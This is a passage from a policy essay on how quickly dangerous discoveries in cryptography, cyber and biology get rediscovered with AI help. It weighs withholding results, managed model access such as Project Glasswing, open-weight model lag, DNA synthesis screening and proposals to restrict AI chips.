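Accidental finds like Schrader's could come from a much larger group, since thousands of chemists now use software to look for useful molecules that act on the nervous system. However, these chemists may not notice what they have found, as may have happened with tabun before Schrader. AI research assistants might help them notice by comparing a new result with a vast literature in minutes.

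Model safeguards act on several of these steps. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for suspicious use. Since the cryptographic discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI have been strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used ciphers. These safeguards should work best when the developer knows the danger in advance and the user's purpose is obvious. They would be much less likely to catch an innocent request that happens to lead to an unknown poison. They also miss some obvious cases, as one of the biology trials with beginners showed.

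### How far open-weight models are behind

Safeguards become much less effective once anyone can download a model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* makes the general point that safeguards on these models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. A developer can therefore control who uses a given capability only until open-weight models catch up.

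Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its estimates, put the average lag behind closed models in general ability at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber ability, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, tested the same ability with a newer open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for general ability, based on when a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight one.

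| Estimate | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber ability, so it concluded that open-weight models were catching up. Barry's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's new range, which makes the trend less certain. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also examined GLM-5.2, the open-weight model AISI had examined, and judged its cyber ability significantly weaker than that of the strongest closed American models.

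General scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports that new tests by the company Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open-weight models are weaker than earlier estimates implied. But an open-weight model doesn't have to match the best closed one to be dangerous. Samba's Douglas Bagnall had worried about published fixes being turned into working exploits before users received the update, and in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this with fixes to the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each.

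All these estimates start from the day a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That private lead matters for secrets like the cryptographic weaknesses, which came from unreleased models. If a company withholds a model for four months and open-weight models take another five to match it, the public gets that ability nine months after the company did. This delay is only a rough guide to when somebody will repeat a particular discovery, because two models with the same average score can succeed on different problems.

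### The least cautious finder

A well-meaning person can also spread a discovery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this can happen in a group whose members all want the best outcome for everyone, and can each take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best, a problem the paper names the unilateralist's curse.

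Suppose that several laboratories have found the same dangerous technique, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory independently makes an honest judgment, with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. With one laboratory, the chance of publication is 10%. With five, it is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, and with twenty it is 88%. The chance rises even though each laboratory is as careful as before, because the technique gets published if even the one that most underestimates the harm decides to publish.

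The spring of 1939 fits the unilateralist's curse quite well, because Joliot's group in Paris could by itself end the plan to withhold fission results, and did so for reasons that seemed good to them. The curse also explains why a growing number of finders is a problem even if hardly any are malicious, since each additional person, however careful, might make a mistake that no one can undo.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. The reply *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit history does not clearly favour the principle. Progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. This is a good objection to applying the principle everywhere, but it is weaker for a dangerous technique, where a mistaken publication could be catastrophic and a mistaken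 delay usually loses some time. The objection is stronger again when defenders need the information to protect themselves.

AI could make the curse better or worse. If all twenty laboratories ask the same model whether to publish and follow its advice, they make the same mistakes, and the chance of publication stays at the model's error rate. If AI only increases the number of laboratories that have something to publish, the chance goes up.

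### Which techniques others would soon find

Rediscovery within a year or two looks likely when many people already want the result, a computer can check it, and the work doesn't need a laboratory. This covers many serious flaws in widely used software, at least some weaknesses in standard ciphers, and the unpublished last step of research that is otherwise in print, like the bacterial hypothesis that Google's system found. Rediscovery may take only days if a publicly available model can find the result, but several months to a year is a more reasonable guess if only an unreleased model can.

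It is uncertain how much AI access changes the odds of independent discovery when software can propose answers but only experiments can confirm them, as with new toxic molecules and altered viruses. Faster ideas would help an expert group with a good laboratory much more than a group without one. The effect is also hard to predict for general methods that nobody has asked for. In 1980, AI might have found differential cryptanalysis in an afternoon if somebody had told it to look for statistical patterns between pairs of messages, but nobody outside the secret groups seems to have thought of asking.

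A result looks unlikely to be rediscovered soon if it came from a rare accident or from expensive experiments that only a few laboratories can do, particularly if those laboratories share a funder that has stopped paying. Rediscovery also looks unlikely when hardly anyone has a reason to ask the question. For these results, a slow historical rate of rediscovery is still a fair guide, as long as the finder leaves no hint of what to look for.

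A hint can quickly make rediscovery more likely. When the two companies announced their cryptographic discoveries, they disclosed that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new standards designed to resist quantum computers. Defenders needed to know that, but every other group with a strong model also learned where to search.

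## What this means for nonproliferation

Nonproliferation is policy meant to stop or slow the spread of a dangerous capability, and people have called it futile since the first months of the nuclear age. In the autumn of 1945, Congress was drafting a law to control nuclear research, and many of the scientists who had built the bomb lobbied against secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts their argument that there was "no secret to be kept". They said Soviet scientists were just as able as Americans to discover the same facts about nature, so secrecy could only slow them down slightly. They also said it would harm American science a great deal, because researchers need to communicate.

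Nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to support this view. They had worked on radar during the war, so they knew no atomic secrets and had no duty to keep any. They gave each other seminars on the bomb, using prewar papers and the official history the government released after Nagasaki. None of them was an expert on the topic they presented. By early 1946 they had written a book, and one chapter included the idea behind the Nagasaki bomb, which remained an official secret until 1951.

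General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, insisted that they remove the section on design. An official who negotiated with the group explained that the War Department wanted potential enemies to have to "work out for themselves" the idea. (Soviet spies already had it, so the cut can't have delayed the country that Groves was most worried about.)

Groves could have agreed with the Pennsylvania group that any good physicist might find the idea. They disagreed about whether it was worth making other countries spend time finding it. The slogan "no secret to be kept" conflates two questions, whether anyone can prevent a discovery and whether delaying it is worthwhile. The skill of Soviet physicists largely answers the first question but has little bearing on the second, which depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with that time.

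### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a laboratory finds a dangerous technique. Once the technique is public, there is a 10% chance each year that somebody causes a disaster with it, until a defence is in place. The laboratory can publish now, or it can keep the secret for two years, after which somebody else publishes. The table gives the chance of a disaster over the next twenty years. (The numbers are invented.)

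| Situation | Published now | Secret for two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start work now and need 18 months | 15% | 0% |
| Defenders need 18 months but start only when the technique is public | 15% | 15% |
| No defence is in prospect | 88% | 85% |

A two-year delay before a dangerous technique becomes widely known can remove all of the risk or almost none of it. If no defence is expected, the delay mostly postpones the danger, though somebody may think of a defence in the meantime. If a defence takes 18 months to develop, it can be ready in time only if the defenders know about the technique while it is still secret, as IBM's cipher designers did with differential cryptanalysis.

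In practice, nobody can choose to keep a secret for exactly two years. At a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, a secret has an 85% chance of lasting the 18 months that the defenders need. At about 22% a year, the rate in the earlier example of tenfold effort, the chance is still 68%. At 90% a year, it falls to 3%. So even when others are nearly certain to find a technique within twenty years, a defence can still be likely to be ready first.

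The scientists of 1945 were right that delay does harm, but how much depends on how much research a policy slows down. The American think tank IFP cites an estimate that a group of achievable medical technologies, such as better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would save about 3.6 million lives a year. At that rate, a policy that delayed all of them by one month would lead to roughly 300,000 more deaths. Withholding one dangerous method would usually do far less harm, so the case for delay is much stronger for particular results than for whole fields.

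### "Someone else will find it anyway"

Scientists and companies often justify going ahead by arguing that somebody else is likely to make the same discovery and publish the result or sell the product, so holding back would achieve nothing.

The claim that someone else will go ahead anyway is sometimes false. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, the policy researcher Helen Toner discussed plans to sell hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. Companies said that China would offer the same deal if the United States refused, but China could not make the chips. People who make this claim usually stand to gain from going ahead, so there is reason to ask them for evidence. They can also be honestly mistaken, like the physicists who overestimated their competition in 1939.

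Publishing a dangerous technique can do harm that rediscovery alone would not, even if others would find the technique independently. Publication brings forward the date when the technique becomes public, often by much more than the time until someone else finds it. If someone finds a technique every two years on average, and one finder in ten publishes it, the technique will take about twenty years on average to become public if the first finder stays silent. Publication also gives the technique to people who would never have found it, including those most likely to misuse it, and shows everyone that it is feasible.

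Work on information hazards (the risks of spreading true information) focuses on when to judge whether a result is dangerous and whom to tell about it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recommends considering how a result could cause harm before anyone does the research, because the existing security rules in biology are poorly suited to controlling information. In the case of the altered bird flu viruses, one of its examples, the American advisory board met only after the news was out.

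There are options between publishing widely and telling nobody. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who write about the risks of sharing biological information, note that telling one key researcher, or publishing in a journal for an obscure subfield, can provide almost all the benefit of an idea while avoiding most of the risk. Telling one researcher is still good advice, but an obscure journal now offers much less protection because an AI research assistant can search the whole literature, including journals that few people read.

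The argument that someone else would soon publish anyway also has a logical problem. If someone else would publish the same result next month, publishing today does little harm but also little good, because the benefits would have arrived next month too. Replaceability reduces both the harm and the benefit, so it can't turn a harmful publication into a good one. The argument may even be self-fulfilling. If ten finders each expect the others to publish, all ten may publish, although any of them would have kept quiet if they had trusted the rest to do the same.

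Publishing a dangerous technique is easier to justify when attackers already have it and defenders don't. Some software maintainers use this argument against embargoes on flaws found with AI. But it depends on who has the technique now, and the claim that someone will eventually find it doesn't show that attackers already have it.

### What each strategy assumes

Governments, companies and scientists have tried several ways to limit the harm from dangerous discoveries. Most depend on rediscovery being slow in some respect, but two hardly do.

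| Strategy | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|
| Withholding a result | Others are unlikely to find it before defenders are ready |
| Managed access to an AI model | Less careful developers will need longer to catch up than defenders need to benefit |
| Government access before release | Officials can do something useful in a few weeks |
| Control of materials and services | Every easy route to the harm needs something that suppliers can refuse to sell |
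| Joint abstention | Few groups can do the work, and the others would notice if one of them started |
| Preparation of defences | Defenders know roughly what to prepare for |

Withholding information works best if outsiders don't know there is anything to find. When the Pennsylvania manuscript reached Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, saw that he could ask the group to leave out the whole subject of how to set off a bomb, but that objecting to particular sentences would reveal which guesses were right. He urged the War Department to say that the book did not involve its work and make no further comment. Instead, an official asked the scientists how they could possibly know a certain word. They replied that it was in the dictionary, but they must have realized from the question that the word was important.

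### Project Glasswing and the length of a head start

Managed access means giving a capable model first, or only, to vetted users. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement of 7 April, announced that the company would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Instead, about fifty organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would have access so that they could repair their software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it.

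In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Anthropic's within 6 to 12 months, or 8 to 14 months after the April launch, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* gives a good reason to believe this prediction. The model's skill at hacking came from general improvements that every leading laboratory was already pursuing, so competitors could develop the same skill without copying anything or even being interested in security.

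OpenAI was close behind from the beginning. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* names Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as showing some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had ever measured. This hardly damaged the strategy of giving defenders a head start, because OpenAI also runs a programme for vetted defenders. The head start ends when a developer first releases a comparable model to everyone without effective safeguards, even if more cautious developers built one earlier.

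By Anthropic's own account, the head start is too short to finish defending the world's infrastructure. Anthropic warned in its launch statement that this work "might take years". By June the partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, and the bottleneck was checking, reporting and repairing them. About 200 organizations had access or were about to get it, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools.

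A head start can be valuable even if it is too short to fix every dangerous flaw, because each repair helps on its own, unlike a vaccine, which protects nobody until it is finished. If defenders repair half of the flaws, attackers have only the other half. An early progress report from Anthropic gives some evidence that partners used the time. The latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures come from organizations with an interest in the programme's success, and a count of patches doesn't measure how many attacks the patches prevented.

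Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models. This should help with the shortage of defenders. It also makes vetting more important, since each new user is another person who could leak a flaw or misuse the model.

Restricting access may also make rivals more determined. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou has an interest in saying this, because his industry would benefit from a national effort to match Mythos. But a rival's visible lead can speed up a second discovery, as China's lead on the hydrogen bomb sped up France's development of its own.

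### A month for the government

An American executive order of June 2026 also calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

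Rediscovery is a minor problem over 30 days. Even at a rediscovery rate of 90% a year, the chance that somebody else finds a given result in that time is about 17%. The harder problem is that officials can do only so much in a month. They can test a model for dangerous abilities and repair a few of the worst flaws it finds, but a month is far too short to develop a vaccine or replace old computers in hospitals.

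Early access also lets the government see flaws that it may want to exploit. Officials would then have to choose, as in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for their own use. Outsiders can't judge how officials are using their early access because, according to The Information, the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework.

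### Materials and services

A group that knows exactly how to build an atomic bomb still needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Controls on these materials therefore work even after the design is no longer secret. Governments license exports, measure quantities before and after shipment, and tell their allies about suspicious orders. These controls are probably much of the reason nobody has built Ted Taylor's simple bomb.

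But the knowledge needed to make the material can also spread. The history of laser enrichment shows how hard it is to predict when a new method will make production easier. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes how an American company gave up its laser programme in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 it abandoned a partnership on another laser method, judging it too expensive. Three years later General Electric bought the rights to that method. If a cheap version ever worked, it could weaken controls designed for larger, more conspicuous plants.

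In biology, the closest equivalent to uranium is made-to-order DNA. Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it back. To screen an order, the company checks whether the sequence matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Like the White House's AI Action Plan, IFP recommends concentrating on these companies, because defences such as new vaccines are likely to arrive too slowly for the worst pandemics.

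Screening DNA orders works well for known dangers but less well for new ones. A computer can compare an order with a list of known pathogens, but a sequence newly designed by an AI system may not resemble anything on the list. In that case, checking the customer matters more than checking the sequence. Screening also fails if one supplier doesn't take part, or if laboratories can buy machines to make the DNA themselves.

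### Centrifuges and the reasons for wanting a bomb

The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp doubts that technology controls still do much to stop states from developing nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges, which most countries now use to enrich uranium. He concluded that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Secret studies by the American and British governments had suggested the same.

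Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering tools became able to do what had once been advanced work. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently. The remaining obstacle was the difficulty of running a research programme, which seems to have stopped Libya and possibly Iraq.

This is unusually good evidence that a dangerous technology can become easier to rediscover without anyone leaking it. Yet most of the countries that could have gone on to build weapons, including Italy and Sweden, didn't. Kemp thinks they valued their ties with other countries more than having a bomb, especially when they faced no serious threat, and that norms against nuclear weapons also played a part. He recommends paying more attention to the fears and the desire for status that lead states to want a bomb.

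Kemp's argument has limits even for states. IFP points out that nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than most experts expected, which could be due to controls, motives or both. The two are hard to separate in Kemp's history because the same countries often had weak motives and faced strict controls. The former British diplomat Peter Jenkins describes Kemp's proposal as rebalancing policy away from too much dependence on restricting supply. The proposal doesn't require abolishing the restrictions.

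The lesson is harder to apply to small groups. A government can offer Sweden trade and protection, but it can't offer much to a cult that wants an apocalypse, and public condemnation might even please the cult's leaders. With a few thousand possible attackers, at least one will probably have a motive whatever governments do. Reducing motives is therefore most useful for techniques that only states can use, while controls on materials matter more when a handful of people could use the technique.

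### Agreeing not to look

The response to mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, aims to prevent a discovery altogether. The 38 scientists who warned of its dangers in *Science* in December 2024 recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed them to be safe.

The circumstances favoured an agreement on mirror bacteria. The scientists who warned about them thought that making them was at least a decade away, so nobody had to give up a finished discovery. In 1939, by contrast, two groups were already racing to publish, and the virologists of 2012 paused only after they had their results. Making mirror bacteria would also take many difficult steps and a lot of money. Funders can refuse to pay for the work, and other specialists would have a fair chance of noticing a laboratory that tried it.

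Abstention makes rediscovery less frequent because fewer people are searching, so it doesn't require anyone to keep a secret. But it has to last, and better AI research assistants could reduce the number of specialists and years that the work requires. Abstention also draws attention to the danger, which seems an acceptable risk when a technique takes years of laboratory work, but would be too great a risk if somebody could finish it in a week once they knew it was possible.

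An agreement can do some good even if one party cheats. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* argues that the treaty probably still reduced the effect of biological weapons on world affairs. Only one state, Syria, had recently claimed to possess them, and scientists could not admit to working on them. A secret programme cannot use open recruitment, conferences or help from foreign colleagues, which normally speed up progress.

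### Whether to restrict AI models

AI research assistants could help people find many dangerous techniques, so some experts want to treat the models as dangerous materials. The fullest case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium by licensing each sale, inspecting data centres and requiring chips that can report their location and switch themselves off if smuggled. Companies would also have to protect the weights (parameters) of dangerous models and block malicious use.

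*Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small pariah states. It argues that keeping them from another superpower is implausible, partly because stricter security would drive away many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. It argues that chips are a good point of control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. It also cites a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to create a model and the model's performance.

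Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts the danger but thinks indefinite restriction would fail. The best models are expensive to train, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large garden. Controls on chips can therefore limit who leads the field, but they are much less useful against a terrorist who needs only a model as capable as last year's best.

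Matching an existing AI model's performance has become much cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that two years later. By early 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. In 2026 tests, AISI found a similar fall in the cost of using models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost 28 cents.

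Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that limiting chips would still limit the search for a difficult discovery, which may need thousands of attempts. This is true for the hardest problems. But 10,000 attempts at 28 cents each cost $2,800, so limiting chips would not prevent discoveries that current open-weight models can make through repeated attempts.

Toner proposes treating the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" for preparing defences. She supports modest efforts to lengthen it, such as keeping new models private for a while. Better forecasting also lengthens it. In the earlier example, a defence took 18 months, and a year's warning would have helped the defenders as much as another year of secrecy.

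Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three stages: making harmful use harder or more costly, stopping an attempt from succeeding, and limiting the damage if it does. For an attack on a power grid, these might be better detection of intruders, stronger software, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repairs. The later stages have an advantage against unknown techniques because, although fixing software requires finding the flaw first, engineers can restore power without knowing in advance which flaw an attacker would discover.

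In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. They also think a policy that relies on a single point of control is brittle, since one cheaper way to train models could defeat it. They expect that governments would have to restrict open-weight models and approve each new release to keep the policy working, and would keep demanding more power as the technology improved. They wrote this when the June order was still a rumour. The forced withdrawal of two models that month suggests their worry was reasonable, though the models came back in under three weeks.

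Kapoor and Narayanan cite automated testing tools as a precedent for adaptation. These tools have for years been better than people at finding many software flaws. Anyone could download them, and defenders ended up using them more effectively than attackers. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because newer models can detect flaws that the old tools missed, as Mythos Preview did in the video software. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the early internet went through a period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

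A more serious difficulty is that adaptation also takes time. Toner described a gap of a couple of years between when a capability needs a world-class computing cluster and when it runs on a gaming computer. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. This makes nonproliferation harder, but it also leaves less time for hospitals to replace their software or for governments to build up vaccine production. Toner is not optimistic about the world's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan blame slow government for the lack of investment in resilience so far, but the same governments would have to carry out their plan.

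The best balance between nonproliferation and defence depends on how quickly people can deploy a defence. In cybersecurity, IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough, because the AI that finds a flaw can also help repair it. Parts of biology seem to favour the attacker, and defences take years to build, so IFP also wants some nonproliferation there. Defensive work can also start too early. Proving mathematically that all critical software is secure would be enormously expensive today, but could soon become affordable as models improve.

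The two sides are closer than the word "nonproliferation" suggests. Toner has found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, which isn't far from her own view. Toner, IFP, and Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend DNA synthesis screening. IFP calls it nonproliferation, Kapoor and Narayanan count it as resilience, and Toner lists it as a use of the adaptation buffer. Screening restricts what a malicious person can buy but not which models anyone can use, so people can support it without agreeing on how soon somebody will rediscover a dangerous technique.
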